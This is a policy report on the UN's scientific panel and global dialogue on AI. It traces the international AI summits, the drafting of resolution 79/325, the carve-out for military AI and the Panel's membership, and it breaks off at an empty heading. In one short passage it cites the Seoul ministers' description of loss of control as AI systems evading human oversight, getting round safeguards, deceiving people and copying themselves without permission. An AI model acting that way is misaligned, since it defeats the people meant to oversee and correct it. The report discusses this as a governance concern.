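# The United Nations scientific panel and global dialogue on AI, and whether they can coordinate on frontier risk

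## The AI summits and the origins of the UN bodies

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) on 26 August 2025. The Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report on what research has established about AI. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days at which governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss how to govern AI. Neither body can give orders to governments or companies.

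The AI summits began in November 2023, before the UN bodies existed. Governments met first at Bletchley Park in England, then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The first two summits concentrated on severe dangers from the most powerful AI systems, but by the fourth, the official text barely mentioned these dangers. This has led to interest in whether the UN bodies could take up the subject, and to worry that a forum with 193 countries and many other subjects to cover would handle it worse.

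### What there is to coordinate

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which a few companies in a few countries build. Governments settled on roughly that meaning in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), from the UK government. It applies the term to highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and to some narrower systems that could also do harm. Because the definition depends on the most advanced models of the day, a model that was at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it now.

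Some researchers instead define frontier AI by its potential danger. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) defines it as highly capable AI that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The two definitions usually cover the same systems, but an older model could fall far behind the best ones and still be able to help someone make a weapon.

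Frontier risk is severe harm from frontier AI, such as large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, or loss of human control. Ministers at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit described loss of control more specifically, as systems evading human oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting themselves without permission. Their statement appears in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

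States have reason to deal with frontier risk together because a model that a company trains in one country can help an attacker in a second country harm people in a third, and because a government that restrains its own developers will worry that others are not restraining theirs. From here on, "frontier-risk coordination" means five joint tasks.

To coordinate on frontier risk, states would have to assess the evidence together, so that they negotiate from the same facts about what AI systems can do. They would have to tell one another when a system has caused, or nearly caused, severe harm, and do so quickly enough for others to act. They would have to agree in advance on risk thresholds, the levels of capability or danger at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. They would have to align their tests, so that a result from a laboratory in London means the same thing in Seoul and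 neither government needs to repeat the other's work. Finally, they would have to make commitments precise enough for an outsider to check whether a state or company has kept them, and someone would have to be in a position to check.

These tasks depend on one another. A threshold is of little use if governments all measure it differently, and nobody can tell whether a promise to stop at it has been kept without seeing the measurements. Assessing evidence also demands much less than making checkable commitments. It takes some money and some professors' time, while the commitments require companies to give up some secrecy and states to give up some freedom of action.

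### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain convened the first AI summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. Its key passage warns of the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to make domestic policies in light of them, which could differ from country to country.

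The summits made the most progress on evidence. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), every country present welcomed a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, led by Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. That report grew into the International AI Safety Report.

On the second day, a smaller group of governments and the leading companies also agreed that states would test the next generation of models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union as parties, along with developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. China is not on the list. So already at the first summit, only the general text had everybody's agreement, while the practical arrangement was limited to the United States and its partners.

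Participants discussed thresholds and verifiable commitments but did not adopt any. Several thought that voluntary promises would eventually need a legal footing. One suggestion was to presume a model dangerous until its developer had shown it to be safe, perhaps once the model reached certain capability thresholds, which would act as "gates" before deployment. Another was for governments to test models early in training. The participants agreed to return to these issues at later summits. The declaration does not cover incident sharing.

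### Seoul, May 2024

The second summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024, is the only one whose documents touch on all five tasks. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration and a statement of intent on safety science. Ministers of 27 countries and the European Union signed a longer, more precise statement, and sixteen companies made their own promises.

The ministers went furthest on thresholds, planning "to identify thresholds at which the level of risk" from a frontier model would be severe without safeguards, and to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* describes this as the first time that countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds. The ministers' text does not specify a number or capability level.

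The ministers planned to share evaluation datasets and write common testing guidelines through their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that examine models. They also backed further editions of the science report. The leaders' statement of intent mentions incidents in only one phrase, "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents", in a list of steps that the signatories "may" take. This is a limited start, though no other summit text contains as much.

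The UK government reported that China attended in person and joined the ministers' discussions, but China is not on the list of signatories. Neither are Brazil and Ireland, which had both accepted the Bletchley Declaration. The most precise text governments have produced in this series therefore lacks the signature of one of the two countries that matter most to it.

The companies' promises were the closest the summits came to producing something an outsider could check. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces them in full. The sixteen companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, as well as Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before deployment and, where appropriate, during training. Each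 would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" and explain how its safeguards would keep a model below them. If no safeguard could do this, the company would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each would also publish a safety framework covering these points by the summit in France.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) states that it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached a threshold. But the company chooses the threshold, with input from its home government "as appropriate". It may later change its approach if it explains the change publicly, and it may withhold details that are commercially sensitive or would themselves create risk. The text doesn't appoint anyone to check for breaches. Published thresholds are better than none, since a company that sets an absurd one can be embarrassed,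 but they fall some way short of common rules. The document, last updated in February 2025, also records that more organisations signed up after the summit.

### Paris, February 2025

France hosted the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025 and replaced "safety" in its name with "action". More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, compared with about 150 at Bletchley. Laura Caroli, who wrote *France's AI Action Summit* for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thought the size made agreement much harder but suited a host that wanted to attract money. France announced more than €109 billion in investment.

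The final statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) sets out six priorities: access to AI, trustworthiness, innovation, work, sustainability and international governance. Frontier risk is not among them. In the one paragraph on safety, the signatories praised the first two summits, noted "the voluntary commitments launched there" and promised to keep working on information integrity and transparency.

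The Seoul ministers had planned their threshold proposals for this summit, but the statement contains no such proposals and no explanation of what became of them. It also contains nothing on incidents or on common tests for frontier models. The signatories did take up evidence gathering on other subjects, with observatories for AI's effects on jobs and energy. Caroli wrote that AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. That is slightly too strong, because the word "safe" appears several times, though without the content it had at Bletchley and Seoul.

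The safety agenda of the earlier summits continued outside the main hall. Bengio's group had released the first full International AI Safety Report a week before, and he spent the summit going from one side event to the next. Many of the companies that signed at Seoul had published their frameworks as promised, but Caroli noted that none of them presented its framework at the summit and that they showed products instead.

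Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed the statement, as did the European Union and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain refused, for opposite reasons. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes a British spokesperson as saying that the government agreed with much of the text, but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The prime minister's office denied that Britain was following the United States' lead. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was hard to find exactly what the government disagreed with in the statement.

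Britain's stated reason for not signing was that the statement was too weak on the subjects closest to frontier risk. Within days it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which gives that explanation some support. But Britain could have signed and asked for stronger language later, so it may have had other reasons too.

The United States gave no formal reasons, according to the Law Gazette, but CSIS reported that American officials objected to the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. In his speech, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The American objection matters more for the UN because an objection to multilateralism applies to any text that 193 countries negotiate, whereas Britain's complaint could be met by rewriting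 a paragraph. The United States is also home to more than half of the companies that signed at Seoul.

### New Delhi, February 2026, and Geneva, June 2027

India called the fourth meeting the AI Impact Summit, and this time the United States and the United Kingdom endorsed the declaration. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 endorsers, made up of 87 countries (including China and Russia), the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives 88 and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 91. The totals probably differ because endorsements kept arriving.

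The declaration covers seven themes, from skills and access to energy and science. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never uses "frontier" or "risk". The signatories state that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", then recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". This is much weaker than the warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" 27 months earlier. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the text.

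Of the five tasks, the Delhi summit did not address thresholds or incidents. The closest it came to aligning tests was a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools and benchmarks. Each user may adapt the benchmarks to local conditions, so they would no longer quite be common tests. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports that companies made two voluntary commitments, one on data about how people use AI and one on evaluating models in more languages. Both would produce useful evidence, but neither contains anything like the Seoul promise to stop.

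The United States has not explained why it signed in Delhi after refusing in Paris. The Delhi text dropped most of the features that reportedly put the Americans off in Paris and added a reference to respect for national sovereignty. Its mildness may explain the long list of signatories, but this is an inference.

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti announced the dates in July 2026, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). In August, the government set two priorities under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust": AI as a driver of innovation and social progress, and its reliable and responsible development and use. Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will carry them out, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026). The second priority could include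 work on tests or thresholds, but the Swiss have not announced any so far.

### How the UN came to its own two bodies

While the summits were changing, a separate, slower process involving different people was under way at the UN. It centres on the General Assembly, the only main UN organ in which every member state has a vote. The Assembly can bind states on a few internal matters, such as the UN's budget, but its resolutions on AI are recommendations that states have no legal duty to follow.

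The Assembly adopts most of its resolutions by consensus. The presiding officer asks whether anyone objects and, if nobody does, declares the text adopted without a vote. Consensus is weaker than unanimity, because a state that dislikes the text can stay silent and complain afterwards. In a recorded vote, the public record shows each state's yes, no or abstention, and a sufficient majority can adopt the text over the others' objections. A single objector therefore has no veto, but it can force a vote, and sponsors often soften a text to avoid one because they value the appearance of agreement. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michal Natorski of Maastricht University describes what such forums produce on AI as soft law, and stresses that states keep the final say over it even when companies and campaigners take part.

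In October 2023, shortly before the first summit, Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of outside experts, to propose how the world should govern the technology. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024. According to Natorski's summary, the members found hundreds of guides, frameworks and principles but no comprehensive, representative arrangement to coordinate them, with only a few states participating continuously in the most important ones. The members proposed, among other remedies, an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue at the UN. They did not recommend an international AI agency, and they left monitoring and enforcement for states to consider if the risks grew worse.

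That was a modest choice among the many options proposed. In 2023, Maas and Villalobos mapped 47 proposals for international AI institutions, and Natorski lists the functions they found: building scientific consensus, building political consensus and norms, coordinating regulation, enforcing standards, responding to emergencies, conducting joint research, and sharing benefits. A panel and a dialogue correspond to the first two. Of the five tasks, a panel is well suited to assessing evidence, and states might discuss the other four in a dialogue.

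States took up the idea later in September 2024, when the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation attached to a wider declaration, the Pact for the Future. In the Compact, states decided to create both bodies. Talks on the Compact had already been going on for months, which helps explain the speed. The leaders at Seoul had welcomed the talks in May and said they looked forward to the advisory body's report.

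States agreed to the Panel and the Dialogue in principle five months before the Paris summit, so the UN cannot have decided to create them in response to the summits abandoning safety. At that point Seoul was the most recent summit and the thresholds were still due. The detailed terms came after Paris. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) dates the first paper from Costa Rica and Spain, the two countries leading the negotiations, to 28 February 2025, seventeen days after the summit closed, and the first full draft to 19 March. Its account of the drafts does not link them to the summit.

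Summit hosts have consistently treated the UN as a complement to the summits. In 2023 the British chair noted the "potential for complementarity" between the science report and the UN's advisory body. The Paris signatories reaffirmed their commitment to start the Panel and the Dialogue, "ensuring complementarity and avoiding duplication". Rösti announced the date of the Geneva summit from the floor of the first Dialogue. The clearest case of anyone seeing an alternative to the summits came after Paris, when some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more summits and relying instead on the Compact, the Panel and another existing body, the Global Partnership on AI. They cited the lack of tangible results in Paris, and did not say that the UN would be better at frontier risk.

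The UN did not present its bodies that way either. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications technology, described them in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) as a step towards safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development and towards closing the digital divide. The Assembly scheduled the first two Dialogues alongside UN conferences on those themes, one in Geneva and one in New York.

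In 2023 it was clear how the AI summits and the UN could complement each other. The summits dealt with frontier risk among a small group of countries, while the UN covered AI more broadly and included the countries the summits left out. The summits have since taken on the broader subject and invited most of those countries, and no one has assigned frontier risk to another body.

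## What the General Assembly resolution of August 2025 says

General Assembly resolution 79/325, which established the Panel and the Dialogue, does not assign frontier risk to either of them by name. The text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), has two introductory paragraphs and twelve numbered ones. It does not contain the words "frontier", "incident", "threshold" or "test". It uses "risks" once, in the description of the Panel's work, and "capacity-building", the UN's term for helping countries acquire skills and equipment, three times.

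Frontier risk could still come in under broader wording, and the Panel has more room for it than the Dialogue.

### What the Panel may write

Under paragraph 1, the Panel issues "evidence-based scientific assessments synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Its members compare other people's findings and judge how reliable they are. The resolution gives them no right to examine unreleased models or companies' internal test results.

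Relying on published research is a small limitation for many subjects. Economists publish plenty about AI and jobs, and a good synthesis of their work would be useful. But much of the best evidence on frontier risk is inside the few companies that build the systems, and the Panel has to wait until those companies or their outside testers publish it. The Panel may "consult informally with external experts", so its members can at least talk to people who have seen unpublished evidence.

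The Panel's main product is one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body on global warming, works under a similar rule. The AI Panel can write that models with a certain capability make it much easier for a novice to attack a power grid, and it can compare what different safeguards would achieve, but it cannot tell governments to forbid such models. It could therefore supply nearly all the science needed to set risk thresholds, but states would have to choose the level.

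The Panel may also write thematic briefs, short pieces on one subject, "as it deems necessary". This provision gives the Panel more freedom to address frontier risk than any other in the resolution, because its members can choose a subject without any state's permission. The Assembly asked for one annual report "including thematic briefs", which could mean chapters of the report or separate papers. The Panel treats them as separate papers and issues them between reports. If it had treated them as chapters, it might have had to wait up to a year to write about a new danger.

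The Panel's two Co-Chairs update the Assembly and hear states' views up to twice a year. At one such exchange, on 19 June 2026, the European Union said it looked forward to their first report, according to *EU Statement* (2026) from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. Governments can complain at these meetings or press for a favourite subject, but the resolution gives them no right to approve or amend what the Panel writes. The AI Panel is freer in this respect than the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where governments approve the summaries for policymakers line by line.

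Paragraphs 2 and 3 cover conflicts of interest and how members are chosen. The Panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue, which is the only formal way for the scientists' findings to reach the governments' discussion.

### What the Dialogue may discuss

Paragraph 4 establishes the Dialogue as a platform for governments and "all relevant stakeholders" to discuss international cooperation and share what has worked. Its discussions have a stated purpose, which is to enable AI to contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030 on matters such as poverty, health and education, and to close digital divides between and within countries. Seven subjects follow:

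- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in capacity, including access to computing power in developing countries
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- the compatibility of different countries' approaches to governance
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight" of AI systems
- open-source software, open data and open AI models

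Only the items on safe systems and on human oversight come close to addressing frontier risk. The first could cover a model that breaks into computer networks, and the second a model that evades its operators. But both items are so broad that a delegation could spend all its time on biased hiring software or an official's duty to review automated decisions, which are worthwhile subjects but would teach no one about the most capable models.

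The item on compatible governance could in principle cover common tests, although states did not mention tests in it. The item on open models also bears on frontier risk, because once a developer has released a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), nobody can reliably recall them. States listed the development of open models as a topic for discussion without adding any caution. Vidisha Mishra of the Global Solutions Initiative, a policy organisation in Berlin, and Nicole Manger of the German foreign office called the reference to openness promising but warned that without safeguards it could amplify vulnerabilities (*UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, 2025).

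The stated purpose matters as much as the list. A government that wants to discuss loss of control can expect another to ask what this has to do with development or digital divides. A government raising frontier risk could answer that a large cyberattack on a poor country's hospitals would seriously set back that country's development, but it has to make that argument, whereas access to computing power is already central to the mandate. Capacity-building also has its own paragraph, the ninth, in which the Assembly encourages UN agencies to draw on the work of both bodies, but no paragraph is devoted to safety.

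The Dialogue also has little time. It lasts at most two days, which must include a plenary meeting with a segment for senior government figures, the presentation of the Panel's report, and the thematic discussions. UN meetings usually run six hours a day, or twelve hours over two days. If all 193 member states spoke for three minutes each, they would use more than nine and a half of those hours.

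Under paragraph 7, two Co-Chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, identify the main topics of each Dialogue and write its summary. The word "including" before the seven subjects leaves the list open, so the Co-Chairs could hold a session on frontier risk, though their successors could drop it a year later.

The other paragraphs are mostly procedural. The sixth provides for a launch meeting in New York in September 2025 and sets the first two Dialogues for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The eighth provides for consultations among governments on "common understandings" around the second Dialogue. The tenth and eleventh cover staff and voluntary funding. The twelfth allows the Assembly to decide in its 2027–28 session whether to continue the whole arrangement.

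Mishra and Manger praised the resolution for its detail, which they contrasted with the vague commitments common in multilateral agreements. They are right about the organizational rules, which even set a maximum number of Vice-Chairs. But the text is as vague about the risks themselves as any of the summit declarations, and vaguer than the ministers' statement from Seoul.

The resolution also does not specify how the Dialogue relates to the AI summits. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), a business lobby, had asked in its comments on the first full draft whether the Dialogue's plenary meeting was meant to complement the summits or replace them.

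### The exclusion of military AI

In the first introductory paragraph, states limited the resolution and "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" to the non-military domain. The text does not "refer to artificial intelligence for military purposes", and states did not define that phrase.

Weapons that select their own targets and AI in the command of nuclear forces are among the subjects plainly outside the resolution's scope. Russia told the Assembly that the most relevant military questions already had forums, naming the UN Disarmament Commission and a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons. The expert group deals with weapons and was not set up to examine a general-purpose model that an army uses for planning or breaking into networks.

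The line between civilian and military AI is hard to draw for general-purpose models, because the same model can repair a bank's software and look for weaknesses in a foreign power grid. Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation that followed the talks, warned in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) that the exclusion might leave out many such "dual-use" systems, which have both civilian and military uses.

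The final wording defines the military exclusion by purpose, which probably limits the harm to the Panel's work. On the most natural reading, a commercial model that soldiers could also use stays within the Panel's remit, and only their use of it falls outside. The Panel could then assess whether a publicly sold model helps criminals attack a hospital or terrorists make a pathogen, but not a military cyber unit's use of the same model or a state's biological weapons programme. It could also assess a civilian system that escaped its operators' control, but not a military one.

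A government that dislikes a finding could still argue for a narrower reading, and there is no court or committee to settle the dispute. The limit to non-military matters is in the introduction, not in a numbered paragraph, so it is more a guide to interpretation than an instruction. But the Panel's Co-Chairs appear before the Assembly regularly and would have to defend any report that covered military matters.

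The military exclusion does the most harm to commitments that outsiders can check. Suppose states used the Dialogue to agree that no developer should train a model beyond some level of danger without certain safeguards. The agreement would bind civilian developers, but a defence ministry could still do the same work in its own laboratory. Other governments would know this and have less reason to restrain their own companies. Incident sharing would also be incomplete, because near misses in military systems would go unreported.

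### How the drafts changed

Ambassadors Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain co-facilitated the negotiations. The first consultation took place on 17 January 2025. According to the UN's calendar, *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025), delegations went through the first full draft five times in April and May, and its first revision three times in the last two weeks of May.

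The second revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* of 4 June, already had the structure of the final resolution. The co-facilitators explained in their covering letter that they had based it on states' edits and their own "bridging proposals" (Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, 2025). They kept the title for the third revision of 24 June and the fourth of 17 July. The table compares these drafts with the text the Assembly adopted.

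| | Revision 2 (4 June) | Revision 3 (24 June) | Revision 4 (17 July) | Final text (26 August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Panel assesses "risks"; Dialogue covers safe systems and human oversight | Same | Same | Same |
| Military AI | Only the Compact's actions described as non-military | Resolution itself leaves out military development and use | Limit extends to the activities of both bodies | Same as revision 4 |
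| Panel size | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Limits on membership | None | Two per nationality; no UN staff | Two per affiliation; no UN staff | Two per nationality or affiliation; no UN staff |
| Disclosure of conflicts of interest | Optional | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Updates to the Assembly | Once a year | Up to twice a year | Up to twice a year | Up to twice a year |
| Subjects of the Dialogue | Six | Seven, with open-source software, data and models | Seven | Seven |
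| Text for states to agree by the 2027 review | A chapter on AI governance within the review | A separate resolution | A negotiated declaration | "Common understandings", reached through consultations |

Between June and August, the independence rules became stricter and the military exclusion wider. The wording on risk barely changed in that period, and the important changes to it came earlier.

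In February, the co-facilitators summarised states' first ideas in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). They described a Panel that would look out for future developments and give "early warnings on rapidly evolving AI technologies". The first full draft, of 19 March, dropped both tasks, though the Panel would still assess AI's "capabilities" and produce timely outputs that kept up with rapid advances. The first revision, of 15 May, also dropped "capabilities", according to the summary in CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). The second revision removed the call for "timely and responsive" assessments and added the rule against prescription.

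The loss of "capabilities" probably matters little, because nobody can assess the risk of a cyberattack without asking what the model can do. The loss of early warning is more serious, because a body with that task would have had a duty to speak up between reports, whereas the Panel may choose whether to do so. The available documents do not show who wanted either cut. Business did not ask for the removal of "capabilities", which the ICC kept in its proposed wording. It did ask for a clear statement that the Panel would conduct no new research, and the phrase about "existing research" appeared in the next draft. Governments may well have wanted the same thing, so the change cannot be attributed to lobbying alone.

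Successive drafts gave both safety and development more prominence in the Dialogue's mandate. The first full draft contained no item on safety. The first revision listed nine functions, including safe systems, in eighth place, and contributing to the development goals. The second revision moved safe systems to first place, but it also took development and digital divides off the list and made addressing them the Dialogue's overall purpose.

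That second change matches a request from the Group of 77 and China, the bloc of 134 developing countries, which insisted in a statement of 14 March that both bodies keep their focus on sustainable development (Group of 77 and China, 2025). The bloc also influenced the longer text on capacity. Global Partners Digital reported in mid-June that the bloc could not support the second revision and wanted arrangements that gave priority to helping developing countries. A week later, the third revision had a much fuller item on capacity gaps and a new paragraph on capacity-building.

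The bloc fared worse on structure. It had proposed a plenary of government representatives above the scientists, with an elected bureau. The first revision contained a smaller version, a "Plenary on AI" that would discuss the Panel's work and elect half of the committee that appointed the Panel's members. The co-facilitators removed both in the second revision. Updates to the Assembly up to twice a year look like a compromise between the bloc's plan and the EU's wish for an independent Panel. The first revision had already set the Panel's final size at 40 members, whereas the first full draft had two committees with 60 seats in total.

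It is harder to say who wanted the military exclusion. Russia stressed it when the Assembly adopted the resolution, so it supported the exclusion but may not have proposed it. The Assembly's resolution 78/265 of March 2024, which the United States led, had already covered only non-military AI.

It is clearer who wanted the changes to the follow-up text. The Group of 77 and China wanted the Dialogue to result in policy recommendations or shared governance frameworks. The United States thought that agreeing on common understandings was unnecessary and would spoil the Dialogue as a place for frank discussion. The ICC also favoured non-binding outcomes, so that participants would not have to negotiate over wording. The final compromise leaves states something to agree on in 2027, but it omits the word "declaration" and replaces "negotiations" with "consultations".

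In their letter of 17 July, the co-facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), called the fourth revision the "final draft" and put it under a silence procedure, in which a text goes forward unless a state objects by a deadline. The deadline was 1 p.m. on 18 July. A fifth revision dated 1 August accompanies the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025), so presumably at least one state objected. The softer wording on the 2027 text and the restored limit on nationality both appeared after the deadline.

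### Adoption without a vote

On 26 August 2025, the President of the General Assembly, Philémon Yang, asked whether the Assembly wished to adopt the draft. Nobody objected, so the resolution passed by consensus. The same morning, the United States demanded a recorded vote on an unrelated text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. The United States lost that vote 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. It could also have forced a vote on the AI resolution, but chose not to.

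The Group of 77 and China (2025), represented by Iraq, called the outcome balanced and joined the consensus, but warned that its flexibility was not "a willingness to compromise on our core priorities". Its top priority was capacity-building, and it had also sought a meaningful part in nominations and a clear outcome for the Dialogue. Iran, a member of the bloc, was blunter and regretted that the bloc's main demands had been "largely disregarded".

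Denmark's representative, speaking for the European Union, said that the process had been "tougher than expected" and that the EU was not entirely satisfied with the text, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025). The EU had prioritised the scientific independence of the Panel and a Dialogue open to companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments. It was pleased to signal that the UN remained relevant.

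Neither statement dealt with large cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. China came closest in its own speech, which called for global cooperation to keep AI development "safe, reliable, fair, and under control". Delegations had spent eight months on who would choose the scientists, who would take part and what developing countries would gain. Frontier risk is probably absent from the text more because of those priorities than because of any campaign to keep it out.

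Two countries qualified their consent. Argentina let the resolution pass but dissociated itself from the whole text, recording that it did not accept it. The United States dissociated itself from the references to the development goals and to gender, and rejected attempts by global bodies "to assert undue influence over AI governance".

The President of the General Assembly submitted the draft resolution on 18 August, according to the UN General Assembly's record of it, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Some commentators describe the United States as the sponsor, probably because they have confused the resolution with the American-led one of March 2024. The two are easy to mix up because the 2025 text refers to the earlier resolution and takes the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" from its title.

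## How the Panel is chosen, staffed and kept independent

After the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, Secretary-General António Guterres had to find 40 experts whom nearly all member states could accept. The experts then had to work out for themselves how to write a report together, using borrowed staff and donated money.

### From the open call to the appointment

Guterres took applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025. According to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, applicants had to complete a form in English and email a CV of no more than three pages, for a post that carries no pay. The UN wanted people who study AI itself, people who apply it in fields such as health and farming, and people who study its effects, including its ethics, law and risks. The call mentions "reliability, safety & alignment" once, in a long list of technical subjects. (Alignment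 is the work of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend.)

Governments could nominate people too, and Guterres had to give their nominees "due consideration". He could pick no more than two people with the same nationality or employer, and no UN staff.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, and about one in 65 succeeded. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres says three UN bodies conducted an "independent review" of the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the cultural and scientific agency UNESCO, and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), which is part of the Secretary-General's own staff. According to the UN, the reviewers judged expertise first, then looked for a balance of disciplines, regions, sexes and levels of development.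 The UN does not explain how they weighed these against one another, and its list of members does not show which members governments had nominated.

Guterres sent his list to the Assembly on 4 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The Assembly appointed all 40 on 12 February, in a recorded vote that the United States requested and lost. States voted on the list as a whole, so a government that objected to one person had to accept that person or withhold support from the other 39.

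All members' terms end on 11 February 2029. The resolution doesn't provide for staggering terms or replacing members who leave. Unless the Assembly reappoints some members, the Panel will have to start again in 2029 with an entirely new group.

### Who the members are

The United Nations' official list, *Panel Members*, shows members from 37 countries, and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, gives the same figure. Maria Ressa, one of the two Co-Chairs, told the Assembly that the members came from 33 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two members each. The Panel has 19 women and 21 men.

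Under the UN's regional groupings, the Panel has 15 members from Western Europe and the countries grouped with it (including the United States, Canada, Australia, Israel and Türkiye), ten from Asia and the Pacific, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. Africa has about half as many seats as the Western group, although it has roughly twice as many states.

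Nationality is also a poor guide to where members work. Only two are listed as Americans, but six others hold posts at American universities, including the members from Iran, Senegal, Latvia, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. The members from Egypt and Nigeria work in Switzerland and Canada, respectively. These are strong researchers, and the Panel would be worse without them, but governments that hoped for first-hand evidence of how AI affects Senegal, for example, may get it from a researcher based at Princeton.

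Most members are academic computer scientists. The rest include a philosopher, a physicist who studies radiation in space, a physician and an expert on children's rights online.

Only three of the 40 members work on frontier safety, by a generous count of their official biographies. Yoshua Bengio, the other Co-Chair, is co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build safer AI systems. Maximilian Nickel leads research at Meta on the alignment and governance of frontier AI. Qinghua Lu of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, contributes to national and international work on AI safety. Another member, Lior Rokach, applies machine learning to cybersecurity, and no biography mentions biological weapons. The biographies are only two or three sentences long, so the true number working on frontier safety is probably somewhat higher. The panel must also cover jobs, schools, farming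 and languages, so it was always unlikely to have many specialists in loss of control.

Six members hold posts at companies. Four of them work for large American technology firms: Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft, Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Nickel at Meta and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. Román Orús is a co-founder and the chief scientist of Multiverse Computing, and Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian state-owned bank that builds its own language models. The count rises to eight if it includes Tuka Alhanai, a founding partner of an AI services firm, and Awa Bousso Dramé, who runs a company called CoastGIS. No member works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

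The members elected Bengio and Ressa as Co-Chairs at their first meeting, on 3 March 2026. The resolution requires one Co-Chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and Bengio is from Canada and Ressa from the Philippines. Ressa is a journalist who co-founded the news site Rappler and received the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. She is mainly concerned that people are losing the ability to agree on facts, while Bengio worries more about systems that their makers cannot control.

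Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report. When Britain asked how the Panel would avoid duplicating that report, Ressa replied that members had relied on its synthesis of the evidence. This saves a good deal of work, but any mistake in the safety report could carry over into the Panel's report, and a government that distrusts Bengio has a reason to discount both.

### Rules the members wrote for themselves

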